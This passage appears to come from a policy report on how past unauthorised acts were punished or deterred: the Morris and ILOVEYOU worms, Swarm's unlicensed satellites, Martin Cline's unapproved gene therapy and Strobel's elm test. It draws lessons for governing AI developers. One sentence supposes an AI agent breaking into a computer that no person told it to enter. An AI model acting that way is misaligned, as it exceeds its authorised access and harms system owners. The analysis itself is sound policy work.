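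The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The law review article *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?* argued that this refusal sent a deterrent message to people who write malicious software, but that federal and state laws were still too vague to police them. Other defendants also failed with Morris's argument about intent. Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, cites *United States v. Sablan*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states rejected it in 1996.

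### How Congress changed the intent element

Congress was reconsidering the offence before Morris's appeal. In April 1990, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill, reprinted in the newsletter CuD's *Computer Abuse Act Amendment* (1990), that distinguished between degrees of fault. Harming a computer with a malicious program would be a felony with up to five years in prison if done intentionally, and a misdemeanor with up to one year if done recklessly.

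A 1994 amendment followed the same plan. It defined recklessness as disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of damage, according to the text in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*. It also removed the requirement of unauthorized access. The 1986 offence had not applied to employees who planted destructive code in systems they were allowed to use, and the Justice Department had to let some of them go free. The amendment covered such employees, but a trespasser who caused damage by accident no longer committed this offence.

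Two years later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) argued that such a rule would "openly invite hackers to break into computer systems". In the committee's view, the intentional trespass made the conduct criminal, so trespassers should be liable even for damage they had not foreseen. Congress agreed and divided the offence according to the offender's state of mind and whether the offender was authorized to access the system. The table shows the result under each version of the law, and its 1986 column follows the Second Circuit's interpretation.

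| Who caused the damage, and how | 1986 | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, intentionally | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| Outsider, recklessly | Felony | Misdemeanor | Felony |
| Outsider, negligently or by accident | Felony | No crime | Misdemeanor |
| Authorized user, intentionally | No crime | Felony | Felony |
| Authorized user, recklessly | No crime | Misdemeanor | No crime |
| Authorized user, negligently or by accident | No crime | No crime | No crime |

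Morris would have been treated differently under each version. If he had released his worm in 1995, prosecutors would have needed to prove at least recklessness, and Cornell's finding of reckless disregard would have pointed to a misdemeanor. In 1997, the same recklessness would again have been a felony. If a jury had believed the damage was purely accidental, he would have faced at most a year in prison. The 1996 law therefore kept the Morris ruling's principle that an intruder is responsible for unintended damage, but reduced the penalty. It also raised the general threshold for financial loss from $1,000 to $5,000.

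These amendments were reactive rules. The Justice Department's *1021. 18 U.S.C. § 1030* explains that the 1996 changes affect prosecutions for conduct after they were enacted that October. Congress amended the act in seven different years between 1988 and 2002, according to the department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section. The three levels of fault for outsiders remain, and all of them require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. That requirement is difficult to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer that no person told it to enter.

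### The first computer emergency response team

One non-punitive official response to the Morris worm was a Computer Emergency Response Team, hosted by Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had put forward funding for the team by the end of November 1988, according to IFLScience's *In 1988 a college kid's screwup changed the internet forever*.

The worm had shown why such a team might be useful. Programmers at many sites were all trying to understand the same program while communicating over a network it had clogged, and Morris's instructions for stopping it arrived too late. A permanent team could collect reports and distribute fixes from one place. It could also limit the damage when prosecutors could not identify a program's author, or when the author lived in a country without a suitable law.

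### ILOVEYOU and the search for an offence

The ILOVEYOU worm, also known as the Love Bug, began to spread on 4 May 2000. It arrived as an attachment to an email that looked like a love letter. When someone opened the attachment, the worm overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in that person's address book. It hit at least 45 million computers, including some at the Pentagon and the British Parliament, according to BBC News' *Plea to revive Love Bug charges* (2000). Damage estimates ran to billions of dollars.

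Investigators traced the worm to Manila and then to Onel de Guzman, a student at a local computer college. The college had rejected his thesis, which contained a very similar program. De Guzman admitted that he might have released the worm by accident.

The National Bureau of Investigation, the Philippine counterpart of the FBI, now needed a law to charge him under. It settled on a 1998 law against fraud with "access devices", a term that covered passwords and account numbers as well as credit cards. The law applied to people who used such a device to get cash, products or a service dishonestly, and it carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. But a senior Justice Department official decided that same month that the law did not apply to computer crimes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reported. Pinsent Masons' *Lack of law for Love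 Bug case* identifies the official as Chief State Counsel Elmer Bautista, who pointed out that the law did not mention computer hacking or its effects. In June, prosecutors closed the case against another suspect, the bank worker Reonel Ramones. One prosecutor admitted that no law applied, according to Pinsent Masons' *Case dropped against Love Bug suspect*.

The investigators nevertheless charged de Guzman on 29 June with theft and with violating the 1998 credit card law. The Justice Department dismissed the charges in August. It concluded that the law did not cover hacking and that the evidence of theft was inadequate, CBS News reported. The lack of a computer crime law was therefore only part of the reason de Guzman went free.

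In September the bureau asked the department to reconsider, arguing that the worm had used an unauthorized access device and that the law could apply to people who stole computer passwords. The argument had some merit, because the worm tried to download a second program that stole passwords for dial-up internet accounts, and somebody who uses a stolen password to get online obtains a service without paying. But a conviction on that basis would have punished a fairly minor fraud without addressing the destroyed files, which were the reason anybody was looking for de Guzman.

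The dismissal in August does not seem to have ended the matter. A year after the outbreak, the head of the bureau's computer crime division said a court was still waiting for the defence's final argument, according to The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001). No conviction followed. American prosecutors could not easily prosecute the suspect themselves, because the extradition treaty between the two countries covers only acts that are crimes in both.

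### The Electronic Commerce Act

On 14 June 2000, less than six weeks after the worm appeared, President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act, which gave the Philippines the law that investigators had needed. Most of the act concerns the validity of electronic contracts and signatures, but Section 33(a) makes it a crime to enter or interfere with a computer system without authorization. This specifically includes "the introduction of computer viruses and the like" when they destroy, alter or steal electronic data. *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000), as published in the Official Gazette of the Republic of the Philippines, sets the penalty at six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos (roughly $2,300 at the time), with a maximum that depends on the damage.

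The worm probably sped up the passage of this law but did not inspire it. Cutler (2000) reported in *Philippines / Cyber Law* that a member of the Philippine Congress had introduced the bill four years earlier. If Congress had passed it more quickly, a usable offence would have been in place before de Guzman finished his thesis.

The act took effect after two newspapers published it on 19 June, 46 days after the worm's release. The Philippine constitution, like the American one, prohibits ex post facto laws, so Section 33(a) could not apply to de Guzman. Ten days after the act took effect, prosecutors therefore had to charge him under the old law. The legality principle protected someone who had apparently caused enormous harm. The Philippine Justice Department read its own code narrowly, unlike the Chinese court that convicted He Jiankui, which accepted a broad reading of an existing offence.

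Section 33(a) of the new act does not clearly state whether a person who releases a virus by accident commits the crime, and de Guzman had explained his release as an accident. Sosa, writing about the country's cybercrime law, says the act covers only limited online crime. A broader Philippine statute from 2012 punishes both intentional and reckless damage to data, including the transmission of viruses.

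### What happened to the two authors

Morris's conviction did not end his career. He completed a doctorate at Harvard and became a professor of computer science at MIT. In 1995 he co-founded Viaweb, an online-shop software company that Yahoo bought three years later. He also co-founded Y Combinator, an investment firm that has funded thousands of start-ups. Nobody has accused him of releasing another worm. But he had tried to avoid doing damage with the first one, and he may have learned more from seeing it crash computers across the country than from his sentence.

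Shortly after the dismissal, de Guzman told reporters that he was receiving one job offer after another, according to The Irish Times' *Love bug suspect gets job offers*. A year later, he was doing occasional programming for friends and had apparently accepted no regular job. About two decades after the outbreak, when he was repairing phones in Manila, he told the journalist Geoff White that he had written and released the worm. De Guzman went unpunished, but his career was far less successful than that of the man convicted of a felony in 1990.

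### Later sentences and later worms

Other authors of worms and viruses received sentences ranging from community service to less than two years in prison.

| Author | Program | Country | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Smith | Melissa, 1999 | United States | 20 months in prison, $5,000 fine |
| Jan de Wit | Anna Kournikova, 2001 | Netherlands | 150 hours of community service |
| Jeffrey Lee Parson | A variant of Blaster, 2003 | United States | 18 months in prison |
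| Sven Jaschan | Netsky and Sasser, 2004 | Germany | 21 months, suspended |

Smith's case shows how slow the process could be. His virus spread through email in March 1999, and he pleaded guilty that December. He then helped the FBI find other virus authors, and the federal court did not sentence him until May 2002.

After Morris's conviction, the response team at Carnegie Mellon recorded a 498% increase in computer intrusions from 1991 through 1994. Most of these were not worms. The internet was also growing very quickly, so attacks per connected computer may have risen much less or even fallen. Punishment was unlikely in any case. The team counted 2,460 incidents in 1994, while a 1996 study by the US Sentencing Commission found only 174 cases with a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The true gap was somewhat smaller, because prosecutors charged some hackers under fraud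 laws instead.

Large worms continued to appear after the Philippine case, including Code Red and Nimda in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, and Sasser in 2004. From the middle of that decade, individuals seem to have released fewer worms out of curiosity or for fame. It is hard to tell whether prison sentences contributed, because several other things changed at about the same time. Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows in 2004, email services became better at blocking dangerous attachments, and criminals discovered that quiet programs earned more money than conspicuous ones. Worms did not disappear, however. Conficker infected millions of computers from 2008, and the US government blamed two extremely destructive outbreaks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, on North Korea and Russia respectively, whose state hackers have little reason to fear prosecution at home.

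These figures don't include programmers who considered releasing a worm and decided against it. Worms could have become more common despite effective deterrence if far more people had acquired the means to write one, or rarer without any deterrence if they had stopped working or making money. Worms also cross borders more easily than criminal law does. De Guzman released his five months after Smith pleaded guilty in New Jersey, but as a student in Manila he faced little threat of an American prison sentence.

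## Swarm Technologies: a fine for launching satellites without a licence

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, planned to relay short messages through very small satellites. An American company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, to operate a communications satellite. Swarm applied for one, the FCC refused, and Swarm launched anyway. The rules were much clearer than in the embryo and worm cases, where lawyers argued about whether any existing crime fitted the act.

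Swarm's April 2017 application covered four satellites and two ground stations. Each satellite was a quarter of the size of a standard cubesat, which is a 10-centimetre cube. The FCC refused the application in December because radar might fail to track such thin objects, leaving operators of other spacecraft unable to avoid them. On 12 January 2018 an Indian rocket carried all four satellites into orbit. Swarm later told the FCC that its lawyers had thought it might get authorization after the fact, as Pressman (2018) reports in *How Satellite Startup Swarm Returned to Space After an Illicit Launch*.

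### The consent decree

The FCC closed its investigation in December 2018 with a consent decree, a settlement in which a party accepts a penalty and conditions. In the order adopting it, the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), the commissioners complained that Swarm had admitted the launch only after they discovered it. The company accepted that it had broken the law in several ways:

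- It deployed and operated the four satellites without authorization.
- Its ground stations in Georgia exchanged signals with them for more than a week.
- It tested radio links between weather balloons and ground stations in 2017, partly from cars driving around Palo Alto.
- It tested other satellite and ground equipment before the launch without permission.

The tests were discovered only because the launch had prompted an investigation. These acts violated two sections of the Communications Act of 1934 and four FCC rules. The FCC applied existing law, so the fine did not conflict with the legality principle.

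Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. It had two months to appoint a compliance officer and write procedures and checklists for its staff, according to Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch*. For three years it also had to notify the FCC soon after buying a place on a rocket, when it shipped the satellites, when technicians attached them to the rocket, and around the time of launch. Officials therefore had several chances to stop an unlicensed satellite before launch.

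### How large the payment was

The FCC's guidelines set a base fine of $10,000 for operating without authorization. *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (Flick, Cohen and Kessler, 2019) describes a case in which the FCC proposed that amount for a Michigan radio station that had broadcast at reduced power without permission for more than four years. Swarm paid ninety times as much. The FCC can go above the base amount by counting violations separately and fining deliberate ones more heavily. But even if it had counted each of the four satellites separately for each of the eight days of transmissions, the base fines would have come to only $320,000.

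Swarm's penalty was also high for a satellite case. The table compares it with two other settlements from the FCC's April 2024 presentation *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, and with a small settlement the FCC reached with R2 Space.

| Company | Year | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 2018 | Launched and operated four satellites after a refusal | $900,000 |
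| DISH | 2023 | Retired a satellite 122 km above its working orbit instead of 300 km | $150,000 |
| L3Harris | 2019 | Transmitted 324 times outside its authorized frequencies | $100,000 |
| R2 Space | 2024 | Transferred control of a satellite licence without approval | $8,000 |

The FCC imposes much larger fines in other fields. SpaceNews pointed out that the agency had fined one robocall operation $120 million the same year.

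When Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 to settle the case, it had grants from NASA, the US Navy and the National Science Foundation but had announced no private backers, according to Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty*. The penalty was a serious expense for a start-up living on grants, but it equalled just 3.6% of the $25 million that Swarm announced it had raised from investors about a month later, in January 2019.

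### What the commissioners thought of it

The FCC's enforcement staff had first agreed on a penalty of about half the final amount. Several commissioners wanted a larger one because the agency had never dealt with such a case, so the staff had to reopen negotiations. *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai* says his colleagues' involvement "ultimately produced a better outcome".

Commissioner Michael O'Rielly voted for the settlement but called even the higher amount "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). He expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent. Tim Farrar, a satellite consultant, also thought the coverage would discourage other operators.

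The publicity does not seem to have lost Swarm much business, however. When it applied for its next licence, some twenty organizations, including Vodafone and a subsidiary of Ford, wrote to the FCC in support, and many of them planned to use its network. Bad press may deter a company that sells to the public more than one whose customers mainly want cheap data from remote places.

### The threat to future licences

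Swarm could not earn anything in the United States without the FCC's continued cooperation. It needed permission for each additional satellite, and separately for its ground stations and its customers' terminals. The FCC could therefore close the business by refusing permission, without imposing a fine.

The agency began to use this power less than two months after the launch. Four days before the Indian rocket took off, Swarm had applied to launch another four satellites, this time of standard cubesat size. The FCC, unaware of the unauthorized launch, approved them in February. On 7 March it set the approval aside to consider whether that launch affected Swarm's "qualifications to be a Commission licensee", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Don't launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018). Swarm lost its place on a rocket that was due to fly in April.

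A small risk of losing all future licences can matter more to a company than a fine it is sure to pay. Suppose a start-up expects to be worth $25 million if it can operate and nothing if it cannot. A 4% chance of exclusion then has an expected cost of $1 million, more than Swarm paid. The threat also works on a company with little cash. A regulator cannot collect a $25 million fine from a start-up that has $2 million, but it can take away the future income that attracts investors.

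This power depends on the company being unable to go elsewhere. In April 2018, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that confusion and erratic enforcement at the FCC were driving satellite makers abroad, according to ARRL's *IEEE SPECTRUM Report* (2018). But a foreign licence does not give a company access to American customers. When Swarm wanted to add up to 450 satellites under German authorization, it still had to ask the FCC for permission to serve the United States, which it did in its *Petition for Declaratory Ruling to Access the U.S. Market* (2020). Governments that licensed AI developers would have similar power over them if the developers needed access to those governments' markets.

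### How Swarm got its licences back

The FCC relented fairly quickly. It gave Swarm a temporary permit to operate satellites from July 2018 to February 2019, according to TechSpot's *FCC fines space startup $900,000 after unsanctioned satellite launch*. In September it approved three standard-sized satellites, which a SpaceX rocket launched on 3 December, before the settlement was final. In the settlement order, the commissioners said they would not hold a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold licences unless material new evidence appeared. This wording is standard in FCC settlements, but it may have mattered more to Swarm than the $900,000 fine.

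One day after the FCC announced the settlement, the company applied to operate 150 satellites. Each measured 11 by 11 by 2.8 centimetres, again a quarter of the standard size. To show that radar could track them, Swarm Technologies' *Application for Authority to Launch and Operate* (2018) included measurements of the four quarter-size satellites already in orbit, which the company had launched illegally.

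The FCC approved the application in October 2019. The conditions included a limit of 600 satellites over the life of the licence and a duty to report if more than 10% failed early. Orbcomm, a competitor, had objected over radio frequencies, and SpaceX had argued that Swarm understated the risk of collisions. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) responds to both companies but does not mention the unlicensed launch.

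SpaceX, the largest satellite operator in the world, bought Swarm for an undisclosed price in 2021, three and a half years after the illegal launch. The two companies needed the FCC's consent to transfer Swarm's licences, so the agency still had some power over the founders when they sold the business, but it approved the transfer.

### Warnings to launch companies and brokers

Spaceflight, a broker in Seattle, had booked Swarm's place on the Indian launch and had relied on customers to obtain their own licences. The FCC addressed such intermediaries in an enforcement advisory on 12 April 2018, warning launch providers that they might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from a rocket, which could disrupt the launch for the other customers. SpaceNews reported that the FCC also told them to be careful with customers who sought another country's approval late in their preparations, because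 this could be a sign of trouble with American regulators.

Spaceflight had already promised stricter checks, and it applied them on the December 2018 flight that carried Swarm's three approved satellites. When one company could not show that it had adequate licences, Spaceflight sealed the company's satellite inside its dispenser, where it would stay until it burned up in the atmosphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018).

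US agencies also review the payloads on a rocket before launch and check whether each has its licences, as the FCC's *Don't Get Grounded* explains. These checks deter unlicensed launches by making them harder to arrange. Even a company that doesn't care about fines has to find someone willing to launch its satellite.

Five days after the advisory, the FCC (2018) also tried to make the rules easier to follow by proposing a simpler application process for small satellites. The proposal was probably in preparation before the Swarm affair, since agencies rarely draft such rules in a few weeks. It still reduced the temptation to launch without a licence, because a company gains less by skipping a short procedure than a long one.

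### Was the fine a price worth paying?

Companies sometimes treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, a pattern researchers have studied in other settings. Swarm's fine can be read this way, given the company's later success. Swarm paid $900,000, and it got four satellites into orbit and collected the tracking data that answered the FCC's main objection. Four quarter-size satellites fit into the space of one standard cubesat, so permission to use them on a large scale could greatly reduce launch costs.

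Launching early helped Swarm less than it seems. If Swarm had waited, it could have launched its approved, standard-size satellites in April 2018, three months after the illegal launch. Instead they went up in December, although ordinary launch problems might have caused some of that delay anyway. Swarm also had to pay lawyers and accept years of supervision. Its lasting gain was the tracking data, but ground tests of its radar reflectors might have been enough to satisfy the FCC.

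Swarm also did not know the penalty in advance. Its lawyers had suggested that approval might follow the launch, and no earlier case showed what the FCC would do if approval did not come. Any published settlement has the drawback of helping later companies estimate the penalty for doing the same thing.

The timing supports the view that the threat to Swarm's licences, more than the fine, changed its behaviour. According to the FCC, the company followed the rules from the start of the investigation in March 2018, nine months before the amount of the fine was announced. Until September it had no valid approval for its next launch and could not be sure of getting one. It went back to standard-size satellites and waited for permission. Fear of a large fine may have contributed, but Swarm had more to lose from being refused approval.

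The effect on other companies is less clear. The FCC suspended Swarm's approval, but it restored the company's access within six months and later approved satellites of the size it had refused. An executive who studied the case might reasonably expect to lose some months and some money after a similar violation, but not the business. The FCC did not use its strongest sanction against Swarm, and nobody knows whether it would use it against the next offender.

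### Later launches

No American company other than Swarm is publicly known to have put a commercial satellite into orbit after the FCC refused it a licence. The FCC's 2024 presentation lists no other case, and the FCC's (2026) settlement with the satellite operator Marlink concerned broken licence conditions.

This absence is weak evidence for deterrence. Swarm was apparently the first company to do such a thing, so American firms had launched satellites for decades without a similar case, even before there was a $900,000 fine to deter them. A few more years without another case would be unsurprising even if the settlement had deterred nobody. But small satellites were becoming much more common, with 335 launched worldwide in 2017 against about 120 the year before, and more start-ups had the opportunity. The brokers' checks could explain the absence equally well as fear of the FCC.

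In December 2020, SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, had refused to waive a limit on risk to the public. Unlike Swarm, SpaceX held a launch licence, but it violated the licence's terms. The FAA suspended tests that could endanger the public and required an investigation, but it did not fine the company, and it allowed the next prototype to fly less than two months later. SpaceX needed future licences at least as much as Swarm did, but that did not deter it from launching. It may have judged, correctly, that the government would not impose a long grounding on a company that carried its astronauts to orbit.

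## Martin Cline: lost grants and position after unapproved gene therapy

A university scientist depends on grants and a post much as Swarm's business depended on the FCC's permission. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), attempted gene therapy on two patients in July 1980 without his university's approval. He lost funding and a senior position as a result, but no prosecutor charged him.

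Both patients had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Cline mixed cells from each patient with DNA that included a healthy haemoglobin gene, irradiated part of the patient's bone marrow to make room, and returned the cells. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and then a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The day after he finished in Italy, UCLA's review board rejected a similar plan it had been considering since May 1979. All four outside experts the board consulted had called it premature.

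Cline also misled people who had agreed to the treatment. A hospital committee in Israel approved a version without recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources in a laboratory. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway because he thought it more likely to work, and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he had flown home. In Italy he had only the spoken approval of one division head. When an ethicist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked him about rumours of the experiments, Cline denied having done them. A newspaper broke the story that October.

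### What each body did

UCLA acted first, asking Cline in October 1980 to step down temporarily as chief of haematology and oncology while it investigated, as The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported. By the time NIH finished its own inquiry in May 1981, he had resigned as chief but remained a professor.

NIH took longer, with a special committee asking UCLA and Cline for more information three times before it concluded that he had broken the federal rules on human subjects and NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. The advisory council of NIH's heart institute then voted, with one member against, for heavier sanctions than the committee had recommended. Cline appealed to the health department's Departmental Appeals Board, whose decision, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), records what each part of NIH did.

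| Body | Sanction |
|---|---|
| UCLA | Asked Cline to step down as division chief, after which he resigned |
| NIH as a whole | Required its advance approval for his new research on people and his recombinant DNA projects, and sent its report to the reviewers of his future applications |
| Heart institute | Withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant |
| Cancer institute | Put conditions on his grants and planned to review them again in six months |
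| Arthritis and diabetes institute | Put conditions on his funding |

Later accounts report a larger financial loss. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* says that Cline lost all his federal research money, and Cook-Deegan writes that NIH ended several grants early. The appeal decision is better evidence for his funding in 1982, and it describes one lost grant and conditions on the rest. Cline may have lost more afterwards. For three years he had to attach the investigation report to his proposals, and Cook-Deegan found that he had much more trouble getting grants than before.

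Cline told the appeals board that NIH had treated him too harshly. The board considered only whether the rules authorized the sanctions and whether NIH had abused its discretion. It upheld the sanctions in August 1982.

### Why a funder could punish conduct abroad

A prosecutor in Los Angeles would have needed a criminal law that covered treatment in foreign hospitals, but NIH could rely on its arrangements with UCLA. In 1977 the health department had approved the university's written assurance that its staff would get local approval for any research that put people at risk. Federal rules extended this duty to experiments at cooperating institutions. The recombinant DNA guidelines covered all such research sponsored by an institution that received NIH support, even when other money paid for a particular experiment. Cline had used NIH support for the early phases, then paid for the treatments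 with non-federal funds that UCLA administered.

The grant Cline lost was for experiments on mice. He had applied for it at about the time of his trip, and NIH awarded it while still investigating him. NIH could withhold the second year's money because each continuation required a finding that further funding was in the government's best interest. The appeals board remarked that NIH's "only recourse" was to deny him money for related research.

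### Why no criminal charge followed

Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research from 1977 onwards. Some legislators wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. None of the bills passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines that Cline broke were therefore conditions of funding, and breaking them was not a crime.

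A prosecutor in Israel or Italy might have argued that the patients' written consent was invalid, since Cline had told them both that he would not insert recombinant DNA. But an injury would have been hard to prove. Soon after the experiment, the Israeli patient was hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm, but Cook-Deegan thinks the cause was more probably the excess iron that accumulates in such patients. Both patients later did well on a conventional treatment and lived for more than a decade.

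### How professional sanctions work

A university or funder can impose a professional sanction without waiting for a new statute. It can also act on weaker grounds than a criminal court, because it is withholding a benefit rather than punishing. Such sanctions aren't necessarily fast. Cook-Deegan calls Cline's punishment "swift and fair", but NIH announced its decision 18 months after the experiments, about as long as an American court took to sentence Robert Tappan Morris for his worm. UCLA was quicker and moved against Cline within weeks of the newspaper story.

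Scientists can judge a colleague's technical excuses better than a jury can. Cline based his plan on an experiment in which mice briefly produced a little of the new gene's protein. He had killed all the existing marrow in those mice and given them a drug that favoured the altered cells. He did neither in his patients, so the treatment was even less likely to help them. The NIH committee and the advisory councils concluded that the data did not justify an experiment on people.

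Cline had resisted outside review at UCLA to keep his ideas from competitors, and the university let him exclude direct competitors from its panel of experts. He later complained that the local board was slow, leaked information and lacked expertise. The appeals board accepted that a faulty process might have been one of his reasons for going ahead, but did not accept it as an excuse.

Two earlier cases show that peers treat some breaches differently from others, and that an investigation can hurt someone who committed none. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Their first use of it resulted from a misunderstanding, and the investigators took no further action. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had his recombinant DNA grants frozen for five months because a form was missing from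 NIH's files, and the investigators then cleared him.

Such sanctions work only on people who need the institution that imposes them. After 1980, the United States in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilization, and private clinics continued it with their own money. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. A funder can punish researchers by withdrawing money only if it is funding them. He Jiankui opened another laboratory with other backing after his dismissal.

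Cline seems to have lost more in reputation than in funding. At the time, he defended himself by pointing to his rare combination of laboratory and clinical skills: "I think that in that sense, I must be unique." Over fifteen years later, Cook-Deegan wrote that nearly all molecular biologists would recognize Cline's name. Cook-Deegan argued that if Cline had acted for fame, a penalty that fell mainly on his reputation was proportionate.

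### Federal review of gene transfer

The national review system that followed had more than one origin. In June 1980, a month before Cline's experiments, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders warned President Jimmy Carter in a letter that no agency was adequately overseeing genetic engineering. A presidential commission took up the letter, and its report, *Splicing Life*, suggested that NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could review plans to put altered DNA into people. The committee began work on the idea in April 1983, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

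In February 1984 the committee voted that its full membership must clear every such experiment. *Watch on human experiments* (1984), a news report, attributes the vote largely to the closure of the presidential commission the year before. Cook-Deegan gives Cline's case more weight, and the UCLA review illustrates the problem with local review well. The university's human subjects board and its biosafety committee had each deferred to the other, and Cline's team had then proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that the biosafety rules would not apply. Cutting the DNA probably made the treatment riskier and less likely to work. A national committee could call on better experts and was less exposed to pressure from a university's star researcher.

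The 1984 rule was reactive and did not apply to Cline's earlier conduct. It bound only recipients of federal money, although industry and government agencies agreed to follow it. The committee later drew up more than a hundred questions for applicants to answer.

Approval was slow. Steven Rosenberg, the surgeon who ran the first approved gene transfer, recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee split over his plan in 1988 and that NIH's director then asked for unanimity. In December it voted 13 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin announced a lawsuit the next month, which delayed the first patient's treatment until 22 May 1989. Rosenberg's team used the gene only to label immune cells in order to trace them. Garnett reported in *First Human Gene Therapy Trial Debuts at NIH* that the first approved American trial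 that aimed to treat a disease by adding a gene began in September 1990, after a wait of more than three years for federal approval.

### Did the punishment deter others for a decade?

Ten years passed between Cline's experiments and that trial. Cook-Deegan, writing in the late 1990s, knew of no other deliberate violation of the recombinant DNA guidelines. Cline's punishment may have frightened other doctors into waiting, but these facts don't prove it.

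Other doctors may instead have held back because they had nothing worth trying. The experts who reviewed Cline's plan thought so in 1980, and Steinbrook quotes a 1995 NIH review that still found "significant problems" in "all basic aspects of gene therapy". European regulators first approved a gene therapy for beta-thalassaemia in 2019 and American regulators in 2022, according to *Rise of the planet of rare anemias*. A careful doctor in the 1980s would have waited even if Cline had kept all his NIH grants.

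But Cline used a method that wasn't ready, so the state of the technique cannot fully explain why no equally impatient doctor did the same. Fear of losing their careers may have helped deter those few people. From 1984 they also had a lawful route to a trial, and federal review accounts for at least three years of the delay before 1990. W. French Anderson, who led the 1990 trial, was among the first to hear the rumours about Cline. He waited for permission, but he worked at NIH and could hardly have proceeded without it. The technique and the review process probably explain most of the decade, and Cline's example may have prevented one or two attempts.

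### Gary Strobel's elm trees

In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, injected altered bacteria into 14 elms on campus. He hoped they would produce enough antibiotic to kill the fungus that causes Dutch elm disease. He had permission from neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor his university's biosafety committee.

Strobel first called this "civil disobedience" against excessive regulation. Later he said he had not known of the rule when he began, and carried on after learning of it because an application would have delayed him by a year. He also denied that the bacteria counted as genetically engineered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gene Test on Alfalfa Plots Faces U.S. Probe*, he had altered them by mating them with another bacterium that was engineered, so he should have applied.

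The EPA sent Strobel a letter of reprimand and required a co-sponsor for any experiment he proposed to it in the following year. EPA official John Moore conceded that one might call the sanctions mild. He explained in the Associated Press' *EPA Chastizes Professor for Bacteria Test* (1987) that the law allowed only a warning for a first offence like Strobel's, while a second could bring a $1,000 fine and possibly prosecution.

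Critics had wanted a harsher penalty. The Industrial Biotechnology Association, whose members had to follow the same rules, urged the EPA to "throw the book" at Strobel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Playing fast and loose with genetic engineering research rules* called his conduct "just plain selfishness", although it considered the environmental risk small. Strobel was evidently not deterred by the EPA's action a year earlier against a Californian company that had injected engineered bacteria into trees on its office roof. The EPA fined the company $13,000 according to the Monitor, or $20,000 according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), and withdrew its permit for a field test after finding that it had falsified information in its applications.

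Brock reported in *Campus Reacts to Strobel* that Strobel's colleagues criticized him harshly, but the university's president said he was not upset by the publicity. Cline's university had taken the opposite attitude. Strobel had endangered no patients and had told the biosafety committee what he had done, which may explain some of the difference. He kept his post and ran a federally funded research programme in Montana until 2000.

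The reprimand also drew attention to bacteria that Strobel had designed for a test on alfalfa in 1984. The EPA said it could not investigate because it had had no guidelines in force at the time, but NIH, whose rules were older, set up a panel. Strobel had skipped the application for the elm experiment to save a year. He ended the experiment by cutting down the trees himself with a chainsaw, and workers took the trunks to an incinerator.

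## Encryption software and printable guns: a dropped investigation and a settlement

Gary Strobel could end his experiment with a chainsaw, but a person who publishes a computer file can't undo its release, because anyone who downloaded it may have kept a copy. Two Americans, Philip Zimmermann and Cody Wilson, released files that US export law treated as arms. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over encryption software and then dropped the case. The State Department made Wilson withdraw files for a printable gun, fought him in court for three years and then settled.

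### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts email so that only the intended recipient can read it. In 1991 a US Senate bill included non-binding language urging makers of secure communications equipment to build in a way for the government to read messages. Zimmermann recalls in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he gave PGP away so that Americans would have strong encryption before it became illegal. According to Johnson's *The Crypto Wars*, an announcement of PGP appeared on Peacenet, an online network of political activists, on 5 June 1991 and on Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board, a few hours later.

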